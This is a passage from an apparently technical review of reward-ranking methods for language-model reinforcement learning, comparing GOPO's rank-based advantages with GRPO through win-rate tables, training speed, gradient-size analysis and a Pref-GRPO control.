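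advantage(i) = 2 − 4 × (placeᵢ − 1) / (N − 1)

The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. For the four responses with scores of 8, 7, 4 and 1, the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same advantages. The argument for using only the ranking is that reward models learn from pairwise preferences, so the order of their scores may be more reliable than the size of the gaps.

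Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on summarization and chat, using groups of eight responses. GPT-5 compared each GOPO policy's responses with those of a GRPO policy after the same amount of training. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the response that won a majority of them won the comparison. The table shows GOPO's win rate, averaged over all checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and three sampling temperatures.

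| Policy size | Summarization | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55% | 51% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 53% |

These gains are modest but all in the same direction. The clearer benefit is speed. In the reported runs for summarization and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point its responses were about as good as those of the final GRPO policy, with win rates of 50 to 53%. In one setting, summarization with a 4-billion-parameter policy, GOPO's lead disappeared as training continued, with its win rate falling from 56% over the first four checkpoints to 50% over the last three.

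Part of GOPO's speed may come from larger updates rather than from ranking. GRPO's advantages always have a mean square of 1, while GOPO's have a mean square of 4(N + 1)/(3(N − 1)) for groups of N. For groups of eight, this is 1.71, so GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger. Choi and colleagues prove that this increases the random part of the gradient, and they link it to the policy moving away from its starting point faster. Some optimizers, such as Adam, largely cancel a uniform change in gradient size, but larger advantages still weaken the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. Running the ranks through GRPO's usual formula, which gives advantages from 1.53 to −1.53, would remove the difference in size and leave only the difference in spacing.

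The Pref-GRPO run that computed win rates from UnifiedReward scores is a control for the effect of ranking alone. Without ties, it gives evenly spaced rewards, which GRPO rescales as usual. Ranking alone accounted for about an eighth of the total gain on UniGenBench and a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest came with the change to a pairwise judge.

Both experiments suggest that replacing scores with ranks helps a little. None of the main experiments with RRM, Writing-Zero, ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and Ranking-based Reward Construction includes a run that ranks the responses by their baseline scores. Such a run would need no extra judge calls, because it only requires sorting existing scores. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gains over scalar or pointwise rewards in those experiments comes from a different judge or judging procedure and how much comes from different spacing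 between rewards.
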